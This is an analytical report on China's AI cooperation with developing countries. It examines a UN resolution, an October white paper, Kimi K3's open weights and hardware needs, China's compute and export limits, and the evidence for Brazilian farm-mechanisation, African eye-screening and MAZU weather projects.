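The resolution covers only non-military AI. The General Assembly encourages countries to help developing countries through training, policy exchanges, joint research and technology transfer on terms both sides accept. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. UN members endorsed much of what the October white paper describes, including the idea that countries with less AI should get both practical help and a voice in making rules.

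No country has to act on the resolution. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can make binding decisions on some internal matters, such as the UN's budget, but it can only make recommendations to governments on subjects like AI. The members adopted the resolution by consensus, so there was no public count of supporters and opponents. They could also interpret its terms differently. Chinese officials can cite its call for a non-discriminatory business environment to object to American export controls on AI chips, yet the United States co-sponsored the resolution and kept the controls.

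The resolution still has some use. A developing country that asks for training or equipment can point out that the whole General Assembly, including its richest members, agreed that such help should increase. China can present its projects as a response to a UN request, which makes them look less like a purely Chinese campaign. Neither argument determines how much help a government should give or to whom.

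### Promises made at summits

Agreements between leaders have no legal force either, but some are more specific than the documents above. At a summit in Beijing in September 2024, China and African countries adopted an action plan for 2025 to 2027. According to Lingua Sinica, the plan set up a China-Africa centre for digital technology, and China agreed to facilitate 20 projects in digital infrastructure and digital transformation. "Facilitate" is vague, and a digital infrastructure project may not involve AI. But anyone can check in 2027 whether there are 20 projects, and the reports of the NDRC's plan don't allow a check like that.

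The white paper is closely connected with the SCO's political statements. In June 2025, SCO members agreed a roadmap for AI cooperation in Chengdu, and their leaders endorsed it at the Tianjin summit that September. At the summit, Xi proposed a joint AI application cooperation centre, very probably the one that became a lead compiler of the white paper.

Countries support political texts more readily than treaties. 53 African countries reportedly attended the Beijing summit, where the African side welcomed Xi's 2023 Initiative, but only 13 are among the 37 known signatories of the WAICO agreement. Some of the others may need more time, since the agreement was only a few months old in December 2026. But joining an organisation can also involve fees, staff and a debate in parliament, while praising an initiative requires almost nothing of a government.

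### What the white paper adds

All four of the paths for cooperation that the October white paper's compilers propose have a close match in the NDRC's plan:

- **Sharing technology** corresponds to the actions on data, computing power and open source.
- **Cooperation on people's livelihoods** falls within the action on industry, under which the NDRC wants to spread AI in health care, education and farming as well as in science and manufacturing.
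- **Coordination on security governance** corresponds to the action on governance and overlaps with those on rules and ethics.
- **Capacity-building** corresponds to the action on talent, and is also WAICO's declared priority and the subject of the UN resolution.

The compilers very likely had the plan in front of them, because the NDRC led the plan and its International Cooperation Center helped compile the white paper three months later. The overlap does not prove that they worked from the plan, since they could have reached a similar list from Xi's speech, and most programmes of this kind include training and technology.

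The white paper differs most clearly from the NDRC's plan in its emphasis on people's livelihoods, which it makes a separate path. The plan lists health care and farming alongside manufacturing, and its most specific measure in that area is a set of platforms for industry. The white paper's approach suits its cases, such as eye screening for mothers in Africa, and may appeal more to a health or farming ministry than a plan about industrial cooperation would. Rules and standards have their own action in the plan but no path in the white paper. They may come under security governance, although standards also determine whose products work together, which is a commercial question.

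The press reports mention no new duty, budget or deadline in the white paper. Its main addition is probably its collection of cases, since any that were not in the NDRC's July casebook would give outsiders more projects to check. The full text might also help foreign ministries if it names the institution responsible for each project, because the published accounts of the NDRC's plan don't show whom to contact.

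## What technology does China have to share?

China has strong AI models that anyone can download, but too few AI chips to export many and probably little text in the languages of most partner countries. The October white paper's shared technological foundation consists of models, computing power and text ("corpus data"). Science and Technology Daily gives no quantities for any of the three, so evidence of how much China can share has to come from other sources.

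### What an AI service needs

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer has adjusted by training on huge amounts of text. Training and running a model both take computing power. A corpus is a collection of text or speech that developers use to train a model or adapt it to a new subject or language.

Suppose Tanzania's health ministry wants a telephone helpline that answers nurses' questions in Swahili. It would need something from each part:

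| Part | What the helpline needs |
|---|---|
| Models | A model that handles Swahili reasonably well, another that turns speech into text, and licences that allow the ministry to use them |
| Computing power | Enough chips and electricity to answer every caller at the busiest time of day, or a contract with a company that has them |
| Corpus data | Medical texts in Swahili, recordings of people speaking it, and questions with known answers for testing the system |

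The ministry would not have to train a large model from scratch, which is the most expensive part of the work.

### Does the three-stage history fit the record?

The compilers see China's AI exports as moving through three stages, from single products to complete industry systems and then to the sharing of models and know-how. Examples of each kind are easy to find in 2026:

- **Single technologies and hardware.** Drones guided by BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, sow rice and spray pesticides in Mozambique, Xinhua reported in July 2026. China Daily (2026) mentions 5,300 hectares of this kind of farming in the country's Gaza Province.
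- **Complete industry systems.** In the same report, Xinhua describes a system that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built for South Africa's railways. It helps staff inspect and maintain the network and has reduced safety incidents.
- **Sharing.** The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

China's three kinds of export differ, but they don't form a clear sequence. All three were under way in the same summer, and Xinhua gives no starting dates for the projects in Mozambique and South Africa. Some projects also belong to more than one kind. In Brazil, for example, a large model from China's State Grid helps inspect power lines, so the export is both an AI model and part of an industrial system.

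AI chips fit the history worst, because China shared its models before it had much of the hardware to sell. Alibaba began releasing the weights of its Qwen models in 2023. Huawei started selling its AI data-centre systems worldwide more recently, and had already put its plans for worldwide sales on hold by September 2026, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

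The last stage can also be less generous than it sounds, because free sharing can bring a company paying customers. Moonshot, for example, gives away K3's weights and also sells access to the model on its own servers.

### How good are the models?

Chinese sources usually call these models open-source. "Open-weight" is more precise, because the developers publish the trained parameters but usually not the training data.

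Xinhua put the total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion by July 2026. That suggests very heavy use, but it is not a count of users, since one company can download the same model thousands of times as it starts new servers. The total also does not show how many downloads came from developing countries. Of the models' users, Xinhua describes Airbnb in the most detail, an American company with plenty of money and engineers. Airbnb's customer-service system runs on a Qwen model, and Xinhua reports that the system cut the time to solve a problem from almost three hours to six seconds.

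K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model in the world in August, when Chen and Gu (2026) wrote about it for Global Times in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. Its developer, Moonshot AI, compares it in *Kimi K3* with two of the best closed models available in July, which users could reach only through the American companies that own them. The table shows a few of the scores, in percent.

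| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions in many fields) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

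K3 nearly matches the closed models on some tests and is clearly behind on others. Its lead in long programming tasks may be smaller than it looks. Moonshot ran that comparison itself and notes that Claude Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks. This probably means that a substitute model took over, which may have lowered Claude Fable 5's score.

An outside ranking gave a similar result. K3 scored 57.1 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which placed it fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. American companies have released stronger models since July, so K3 is probably further behind the best models now.

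For a nurses' helpline in Tanzania, which doesn't need the world's best model at physics, how well K3 handles Swahili matters more. None of the tests that Moonshot lists is designed to measure performance in smaller languages.

### What can a user do with downloaded weights?

An organisation that has downloaded a model can run it on its own machines, so patients' questions do not have to leave the country. It can keep using the model even if the developer raises its prices or closes down. It can also train the model further on local examples, a process called fine-tuning, which costs far less than building a new model.

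But users can't tell from the weights what text the developer trained the model on, or rebuild the model from them. They also have to find and install any later improvements themselves. Testing can uncover some security problems and political bias, but it is hard to be sure it has found them all.

The licence for Moonshot's K3 also sets limits. Moonshot wrote the licence itself and describes the model as openly available for research, deployment and further innovation, but a ministry would still need a lawyer to check the terms before building a service on K3. By contrast, DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost any use, including commercial use.

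### Why free weights are not enough

The biggest practical obstacle is memory. To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit into the fast memory attached to AI chips. K3 stores most of its parameters in 4 bits each, so the calculation is simple:

- 2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits
- 11.2 trillion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or about 1.4 terabytes

The real figure is somewhat higher. The 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each block of 32 parameters, which adds about 0.09 terabytes, and the system needs more memory for the conversations it is handling.

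An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them. A server with eight of the newer H200 chips still has too little memory, at about 1.1 terabytes. Dell lists one of its servers with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible with Moonshot AI's K3. Eight of those chips have enough memory, about 2.3 terabytes in total, but such a server typically costs several hundred thousand dollars.

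K3's design reduces calculation but not memory use. The model consists largely of 896 "experts", or groups of parameters, and uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). About 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, are therefore active at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be kept in memory.

A user could keep the weights on an ordinary disk and load the active ones as needed, but the model would run very slowly. The active parameters take up about 52 gigabytes, and a fast disk reads roughly 7 gigabytes a second, so each token could take more than seven seconds. At that speed a 300-token answer would take over half an hour, plus the time K3 takes to write out its reasoning first.

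A small model is much easier to run. One with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs about 4 gigabytes, so it fits on a good laptop and works without an internet connection. It downloads in under half an hour on a 20-megabit connection, while K3 would take about a week. But the small model will make more mistakes, and it is likely to be weakest in languages that were rare in its training data.

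Even with free weights, the Tanzanian ministry would still have to pay for servers, electricity, cooling and engineers, in a region with little equipment to borrow or rent. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to a report on African data centres cited by Xinhua.

A country could still use K3. One server can answer many users, and a national university or a large bank might be able to afford one. The ministry could also rent access from Moonshot or another company. Because K3's weights are open, many companies can offer it and compete on price, whereas the owner of a closed model decides who may sell it. But the ministry would usually have to pay in foreign currency, and nurses' questions would go to somebody else's servers.

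### How much computing power does China have?

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, according to People's Daily Online, which does not give the figure's source or the precision of the calculations. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. AI chips can do about twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as 16-bit ones, so the national figure equals roughly 1.1 million H100 chips if it was measured in 8-bit calculations and 2.2 million if it was measured in 16-bit ones.

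Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They used the visible cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, and estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older Ascend 910B chips were running there.

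Those chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, though Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. The largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity, equivalent to around 1.1 million H100s. That is about as much AI computing power as China reported for the whole country in June, on the lower reading of China's figure.

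The gap at this site will not close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far and projects that its computing power will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

China has less trouble building data centres and powering them. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. They found that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15, so any single figure should be treated with caution. Their totals cover data centres of all kinds, including many without AI chips.

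Chips are the scarcer resource. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. A longer analysis by Epoch AI finds that the main limit is the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026, but Epoch AI expects that lead to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories increase production.

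Some Chinese projects may be larger than Horinger. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, covers a report that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, had finished a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. At full capacity, the site would be far bigger than Horinger, which has about 0.17 gigawatts in use. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, neither under Z.ai's name, so the working part of Z.ai's site was probably still small, unless their search missed it.

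### Can China export it?

Huawei has few chips to spare for other countries. In mid-September 2026 it was still exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Two weeks later Eric Xu, one of its leaders, acknowledged that Huawei could not make enough chips even for China, ServerNews reported in *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu said that Chinese customers come first and that the company has no plans to expand abroad for now, although it supplies a limited number of foreign customers.

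This makes it hard to provide the "more inclusive intelligent computing services" that, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026), the NDRC called for in its July action plan. China could still let foreign users rent time in Chinese data centres without shipping any chips, but they would compete with Chinese companies for scarce machines.

American rules add to the problem. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips covered by US controls has needed a licence if they know the chips will serve a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed and precision. That is about 760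 H100s, under 1% of Horinger's capacity. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence to continue. BIS (2026), the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department, presented the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip export limits by renting computing power in third countries.

If a Chinese company runs an AI tutor for Indonesian schools on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, an arrangement above the threshold now needs American permission. The rule doesn't apply if an Indonesian university downloads K3 and runs it itself, because no Chinese company is using the computing power.

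But the university may have trouble buying the chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil signed the WAICO agreement in July. A Brazilian university that wants the Dell server listed for K3 would have to find a supplier with an American licence, even though K3 is Chinese and free.

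Chinese developers are trying to reduce this dependence. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's Ascend chips for more than a year, ServerNews reports, and in autumn 2026 it released software tools that make the chips easier for other developers to use. DeepSeek is also planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Ascend chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train them.

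Better software would make it less costly to adapt programs to Chinese chips, a problem Zheng Weimin raised at the Beijing conference. If Huawei's production catches up, a partner country could one day buy a complete Chinese system and avoid American licences. For now, better software may make Chinese chips scarcer abroad, because it gives more Chinese companies a reason to buy them.

### Who has the text?

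AI developers take much of their training text from the web, where a few languages dominate. English accounts for more than two-fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers but accounts for well under 0.1% of the pages. Many Swahili speakers write online in English, and much of the material in Swahili is on paper or in untranscribed radio broadcasts.

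Scanning books would help but could not close the gap. Ten thousand books of 100,000 words each would provide a billion words. Developers train large models on ten trillion words or more, so the books would make up at most 0.01% of the training data.

The shortage affects cost as well as quality. K3 has about 160,000 different tokens for all its languages. Developers choose a model's tokens largely by how often they occur in the training text, so a common English word is usually a single token, while a Swahili word may need several. Companies that rent out models normally charge by the token, so the same answer can cost more in Swahili than in English.

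Models apply some of what they learn in languages with a lot of text to related tasks in languages with little, so a country can make progress without trillions of words in its own language. A few thousand carefully checked questions and answers could noticeably improve a Swahili helpline for nurses, but someone who knows both medicine and Swahili has to write or check them.

There is little public evidence of what Chinese projects have supplied. China Daily mentions an ASEAN AI Multilingual Translation Center, but does not report how much text the centre has collected or whether others can download it. The centre is for South-East Asia, so it would do little for African languages.

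In press reports on the white paper, Renmin University's legal model is the closest thing to a corpus. It combines laws and court decisions from major legal systems, and Science and Technology Daily reports that the model is open to members of an alliance for legal education. The full white paper may describe other collections, including some in smaller languages.

Tanzania's broadcasters, courts and schools probably hold far more Swahili text than Chinese companies have to share. A Chinese partner could pay for scanning and transcription or train local staff to do it. The ministry could insist in the contract that the finished corpus stay in Tanzania and that other developers be allowed to use it.

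## Have the farming, health and weather projects worked?

Small Chinese machines have saved some Brazilian farmers a lot of work, but there is little evidence of how much AI contributed. Press accounts of the October white paper report how widely people use the eye-screening technology in Africa and the MAZU weather system, but not how well either performs.

A project has worked if people are better off than they would have been without it. To show that, researchers need a measurement from before the project began (a baseline), a similar group that did not take part (a control group), and enough people in both groups to rule out chance. The full text of the white paper may include such comparisons, but Science and Technology Daily reports only results.

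### Researchers who live among farmers

A Science and Technology Backyard (科技小院) is a small research station in a farming area. Graduate students live there for months or years, study farmers' problems and test solutions on local farms. Chinese institutions have taken the model to Malawi, Zambia and Brazil since 2019, according to Zheng's article *培养本土技术人才 赋能农业生产变革* on the news site Huanqiu.

China Agricultural University opened the first backyard in Hebei province in 2009, and a 2016 paper in Nature reported that grain yields had risen in the surrounding county. But the researchers there mainly taught farmers better ways to grow wheat and maize, so their results don't show what imported machines and AI can do in Brazil.

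The Brazilian project goes back to September 2021, when a non-profit called the International Association for Popular Cooperation brought Brazilian representatives to Yang Minli, a professor at the university, according to Gong (2026) in *Chinese Machinery Empowers Family Farming in Brazil*. Brazil's Landless Workers' Movement (MST), which campaigns for land reform, helped found the association. In February 2024, 31 Chinese machines went into service in and around Apodi, a town in the dry north-east. The partners opened a backyard there that November and a second at the University of Brasília within weeks. Ramos (2024) reports in *Chinese machines arrive in the country, inaugurating the Brazil-China Center* that China's education minister attended the Brasília opening.

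The researchers come in small groups. Three arrived in Apodi in December 2024 to join an earlier group for four months of machine testing, according to Forum Macao's *China-Brazil Agricultural Technology Residency, an attempt to deepen agricultural cooperation* (2025). In *远渡重洋耕南美 科技小院海外兴*, a Farmers' Daily report that the university republished, Zhao and Tang (2026) count ten master's and doctoral students so far. The students repair machines, teach farmers to use them and adapt them to local conditions, for example by changing the distance between the wheels for sandy soil. They also customised a harvester for a farmer who had lost an arm.

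Sources disagree about who paid for the machines. Gong writes that 15 Chinese companies provided 62 machines and more than 60 sets of data equipment. João Pedro Stedile, an MST leader, told a Brasil de Fato podcast in 2024 that China's government was donating the first machines, but Democracia Socialista's *Mecanizar a agricultura familiar e produzir alimentos saudáveis* describes them as gifts from companies. Both could be partly right if some of the companies are state-owned. None of these reports gives a total cost, so the cost of each improvement can't be calculated.

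### How the digital farm works

The most advanced equipment is on a farm outside Brasília. Xinhua Silk Road's *"Smart Courtyards" Breathe New Life into Brazilian Family Farms* (2026) describes a system with four steps:

1. Sensors in the fields measure temperature and humidity and look for pests on leaves, while machines measure the soil as they work.
2. BeiDou base stations pass the data on to a farm-management platform.
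3. Computer models of the crops, pests, soil and local weather turn the data into a planting plan for the farm.
4. A manager follows the plan on a phone or computer and can operate some equipment remotely.

Sérgio Sauer, the professor who heads the programme on the Brazilian side, demonstrated the system. Sauer saw on a soil map that one plot was getting dry, marked the area with a mouse and set the irrigation for 25 minutes. Valves several kilometres away then opened. A person made the decision here, and the system supplied measurements and a remote switch. If AI plays a large part, it is probably in spotting pests and in the models behind the planting plans.

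According to Xinhua Silk Road, these plans cut the cost of labour and materials such as seed and fertiliser by 8 to 12 percent, and better management raised average yields of crops such as maize and sugarcane by 6 to 10 percent. The October white paper gives the same figures.

### What the figures would mean for a farmer

A hypothetical farm sells its harvest for 100 and has costs of 70, including 50 for materials and labour, so its profit is 30. This example assumes that prices and all other costs stay the same.

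| | Before | Low end of the reported gains | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 106 | 110 |
| Materials and labour | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Profit | 30 | 40 | 46 |

Profit rises by a third to a half, although none of the reported changes is larger than 12 percent. The percentage rise would be greater on a farm with a thinner margin. If other costs were 40 instead of 20, profit would go from 10 to between 20 and 26. A large percentage rise in income can therefore come from a modest improvement in farming, or from a farm that earned very little at the start.

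The calculation leaves out the cost of the sensors, the base stations and the platform. If they cost the farmer 10 a year, the gain at the low end disappears. The Chinese partners supplied the equipment during the project, so the farmers probably didn't pay these costs, but a farmer who joined later might.

### How solid are the Brasília figures?

The figures of 8 to 12 percent and 6 to 10 percent appeared in a Xinhua Silk Road article in July 2026, three months before the white paper. Wang (2026) repeated them in August in *Sci-tech Backyard Makes Brazilian Agriculture Smarter*. The three accounts very likely share one origin, so their agreement does not confirm the figures. Neither Xinhua Silk Road nor Wang says how many farms the researchers measured, over how many seasons, or what they compared the farms with.

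Even if the researchers correctly measured the gains at the site outside Brasília, a small farmer might not be able to repeat them. Xinhua Silk Road calls the site a family farm, but Wang describes it as a 500-hectare experimental farm run by a university. A university farm has trained staff, reliable equipment and someone to call when a sensor fails. By contrast, one of the rice growers in Apodi farms five hectares with two relatives.

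The same two articles give different figures for maize. Xinhua Silk Road reports that Chinese technology could raise the efficiency of large-scale maize production by nearly 200 percent, which would almost triple it. Wang writes that efficiency nearly doubled, a rise of just under 100 percent. One of the writers probably misread the original figure.

Changes of 6 to 12 percent are also hard to tell apart from ordinary variation, so one good season on one large farm is weak evidence that the platform works. Suppose yields on similar farms typically differ from the average by about 20 percent. A common rule for planning trials gives the number of farms needed in each group as 16 × (variation ÷ effect)². Detecting a gain of 8 percent would then take 16 × (20 ÷ 8)², or 100 farms with the platform and 100 without. Researchers could use fewer farms by comparing plots on the same farm or by following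 each farm for several years.

Differences in rainfall and seed germination can easily hide a machine's effect on a harvest. For its report *Turning the Key*, the Brazilian food news site O Joio e O Trigo visited two MST settlements in the state of Maranhão in 2025. One had a good rice harvest. The other planted the same variety, but only about 20 percent of the seed germinated and the rains came a month late, so there was nothing for the Chinese harvesters to cut. Comparing the two settlements would have shown a large difference that had nothing to do with technology.

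### Apodi

The reported gains in Apodi are much larger, and they vary between reports. The April figures come from Forum Macao's *Use of Chinese Machinery Increases Farmers' Income in Northeast Brazil* (2026), and the May figures come from Gong, who does not name the town. Science and Technology Daily published figures from the white paper on 2 November, and Zhao and Tang's article followed three weeks later.

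| Published in 2026 | Productivity or efficiency | Farmers' income |
|---|---|---|
| April | Up to seven times higher for lettuce and coriander | Some growth |
| May | No overall figure | Up 80 to 90 percent for lettuce and coriander growers |
| 2 November | Up 80 percent | Up 60 to 80 percent |
| 23 November | Six to seven times higher for lettuce and coriander | Nearly doubled; up 70 to 80 percent for one named farmer |

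Some of these figures may describe different farmers or crops, but the white paper's efficiency figure could also be a mistake. Zhao and Tang report that labour costs fell by about 80 percent. If wages stayed the same, one hour of work would do what five hours did before, which is a 400 percent rise in efficiency. An 80 percent rise would cut labour by only 44 percent. Someone may have turned "labour costs down 80 percent" into "efficiency up 80 percent" while summarising.

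The number of people the project has reached is also unclear. Forum Macao put the figure at nearly 2,000 families in April, and Gong put it at more than 1,000 households a month later. With 62 machines, 2,000 households would mean about 32 per machine, so many households have probably borrowed one for a short time or watched a demonstration. Zhao and Tang count about 400 attendances at 15 training sessions.

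The labour savings are easier to believe, because farmers outside Apodi report similar savings to journalists with no connection to the Chinese partners. In Maranhão, the rice grower Railson Sousa Lima told O Joio e O Trigo that two small Chinese harvesters did 24 days' work in two or three. Zhao and Tang report a similar saving at a settlement in the same state, where cutting a hectare of rice took one person 25 days with a sickle and now takes two people two days with a small harvester. That reduces the labour from 25 person-days to four, or by 84 percent.

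*Máquinas agrícolas de China ayudan a familia brasileña a avanzar* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the day after a harvester in Apodi was lent to a farm fair, a farmer called Diano was asking when it would come back. The story comes from a Chinese state news agency, but it is unsurprising that a farmer would want to keep a machine that replaces weeks of bending and cutting.

### Machinery or AI?

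Most of the gains in Apodi probably come from engines. O Joio e O Trigo describes the Maranhão harvesters as 10 and 15 horsepower machines and mentions no AI in them. Only 1.3 percent of family farms in the north-east have a tractor, and a farmer who switches from a hoe to a motorised machine will save a lot of time whatever software it has.

Gong's main example is Alcione, a farmer who prepared her vegetable plot with a walking tractor, a small machine the user steers from behind. Zhao and Tang report that work on a coriander field used to take her a month, and she can now do two fields that size in a week. Some machines do have digital controls. Xinhua Silk Road mentions a rotary tiller that lets a family prepare five hectares in a morning instead of four days. But an ordinary tiller pulled by the same tractor might be almost as fast.

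The partners could separate the effects of the machines and the digital platform by dividing farms into four groups: one with machines, one with the platform, one with both and one with neither. If farms with both did no better than farms with machines alone, the platform would be adding nothing. Gong's account and Zhao and Tang's account both treat all the equipment together. So does the project's title in the white paper, which refers to "mechanization" even though the white paper presents the project as a case of AI cooperation.

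Saving time also does not automatically raise income. A family has to use the free days to plant more, sell more or earn money elsewhere, and it eventually has to pay for the machine. Zhao and Tang put a typical north-eastern farmer's income at under 20,000 reais a year and the price of a small imported tractor at 60,000. Spread over ten years, the tractor costs 6,000 a year before interest, fuel and repairs. A 60 to 80 percent rise in income is worth 12,000 to 16,000 reais, so a family that bought its own tractor would keep a gain of 30 to 50 percent. Families that share one through a cooperative would keep more.

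Sources also disagree about prices. O Joio e O Trigo reports that the small Chinese harvesters cost about $4,000 each, while the closest alternative sold in Brazil costs 550,000 reais, roughly 25 times as much. Zhao and Tang concede that after shipping, the Chinese machines are not cheaper than similar products in nearby markets. The $4,000 figure may be the factory price.

### Is anyone evaluating the project?

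Brazilian institutions planned a proper test of the machines from the start. *As relações de cooperação com a China e a mecanização da agricultura*, a peer-reviewed 2025 article by Almeida, describes a two-year trial in which researchers from a state university, a federal institute and a state research foundation would monitor the machines together with farmers' cooperatives. Almeida belongs to the MST and helped arrange the cooperation, so the article is an insider's account. Democracia Socialista describes a planned one-year test of the machines' mechanical performance and their effects on output and family life.

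If the two-year trial started when the machines did, it ended in early 2026. Its data would be far more useful than the percentages in newspapers, especially if the researchers recorded how the families farmed before. More data may come from IFRN's *Termo de Execução Descentralizada* (2026), an agreement that the federal institute signed with Brazil's agrarian ministry in May. It provides for both Chinese and Brazilian machines on family farms, and appears to include an environmental assessment. Comparing the two kinds of machine would show whether the Chinese ones are better or whether almost any small machine would help.

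An independent evaluation matters because the partners now have a commercial interest in the project's results, while established tractor manufacturers have reasons to play them down. Ribeiro (2026) reports in *Como China e MST buscam espaço no mercado brasileiro de tratores* that the Sinomach group, whose digital arm helped to found the project, wants to compete in Brazil's market for small tractors, with a 200 million reais factory planned in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Valente (2026) reports in *The Brazilian social movement working with China to help family farms* that the MST hopes to transform that market despite resistance from the established manufacturers.

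Embrapa, Brazil's public agricultural research corporation, would be a better judge than either side. In September 2026 it signed a memorandum with Sinomach Digital to create a centre for AI in family farming (Brasil de Fato, *Embrapa e Sinomach Digital assinam memorando para criar centro bilateral de IA*, 2026). Embrapa's scientists routinely run crop trials and could test the platform the same way. But the memorandum makes Embrapa a partner, so to be a fair judge it would need to publish bad results as readily as good ones.

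### Eye screening for mothers in Africa

The fundus is the inner back surface of the eye. A photograph of it shows the retina, the optic nerve and a network of small blood vessels. The eye is the only place in the body where a doctor can see such vessels directly without cutting, so these photographs can reveal diseases that affect the whole body. High blood pressure can narrow the vessels, and diabetes can make them leak.

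Pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, can kill the mother and the baby and sometimes causes visible changes in the retina. Pregnancy can also speed up eye damage in women with diabetes. Science and Technology Daily does not specify which conditions the African project screens for, but pre-eclampsia and diabetic eye damage are the most likely.

Beijing Airdoc Technology, a company that makes AI for reading eye photographs, developed the system with the Gates Foundation, local medical institutions and a global health research institute. Software of this kind learns from many thousands of photographs that doctors have labelled. It then estimates how likely a new photograph is to show disease, and the health worker refers any woman who scores above a chosen threshold.

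The team made three changes for African clinics:

- **A cheaper camera.** Hospital fundus cameras are expensive, so the developers modified a low-cost one.
- **Offline use.** The software works where the internet connection is weak or missing. This is quite practical, because a typical image classifier has about 25 million parameters and takes up around 100 megabytes. That fits easily on a phone.
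- **Adapted algorithms.** Science and Technology Daily writes that the developers adapted them to "African facial features". A fundus photograph doesn't show the face, so this may refer to positioning the camera, or it may be a loose translation. The back of the eye does tend to be darker in people with more pigment, and software trained mostly on Chinese patients could misread it.

The partners have completed a pilot in Niger and are carrying out "preliminary verification" in Ghana, South Africa and Tanzania. Completing the pilot means that people used the system in real clinics, not that it identified the right women. The verification in the other three countries is probably meant to test this, so the white paper presented the project before all its results were in.

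Science and Technology Daily gives neither of the two numbers that would show how accurate Airdoc's system is: sensitivity, the share of sick women it correctly flags, and specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears. In 2018, American regulators approved their first AI system for diabetic eye disease after a trial in which its sensitivity was about 87 percent and its specificity about 90 percent. China's regulator approved Airdoc's software for the same disease in 2020, which suggests that the company can build a working product, but that approval covered a different use, in different patients, with different cameras.

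The American figures show what clinics might expect from a good system. If 1,000 pregnant women have their eyes photographed and 100 have the disease, the software finds 87 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy women, so about half of those it refers are ill. If only 20 have the disease, it finds about 17 and wrongly flags 98 healthy women, so more than eight in ten referrals are false alarms. Each false alarm may require a day's journey to a hospital.

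AI systems often perform worse in everyday use than in trials. When Google tested its eye-screening system in clinics in Thailand, the software rejected about a fifth of the photographs for poor quality, often because nurses had taken them in dim light, and slow internet connections caused delays. Airdoc's system works offline, which avoids the connection delays, but a cheaper camera could make the photographs worse.

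The most important comparison is with the standard tests for pre-eclampsia, a blood-pressure cuff and a urine test, which cost very little. An eye photograph is worth adding only if it finds cases those tests miss, or finds cases earlier, and if a hospital within reach can treat the women. A trial that followed mothers until after the birth could measure whether the photographs help, though it would take much longer than checking them against a doctor's opinion.

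The Gates Foundation's involvement is a good sign, since the foundation often asks for measured results from the health projects it supports. But according to the newspaper, the foundation is also one of the system's developers. Ideally, the doctors who check the photographs should not work for any of the developers.

### MAZU

MAZU belongs to the China Meteorological Administration, the government's weather service. Weather warnings generally take four steps, and a system like MAZU can help with each:

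1. Satellites, radar and ground stations measure the current state of the atmosphere.
2. A model forecasts what will happen next. Conventional models solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer, often for hours. AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes on far cheaper equipment.
3. Software or a forecaster compares the forecast with danger levels, such as the amount of rain that floods a particular city.
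4. Someone sends a warning to the people at risk, in words they understand, early enough for them to act.

The speed of AI weather models makes them attractive to countries without a supercomputer, but the models still need good measurements to start from. Much of Africa has few weather radars, and a heavy thunderstorm can flood a street between two ground stations without either recording much rain.

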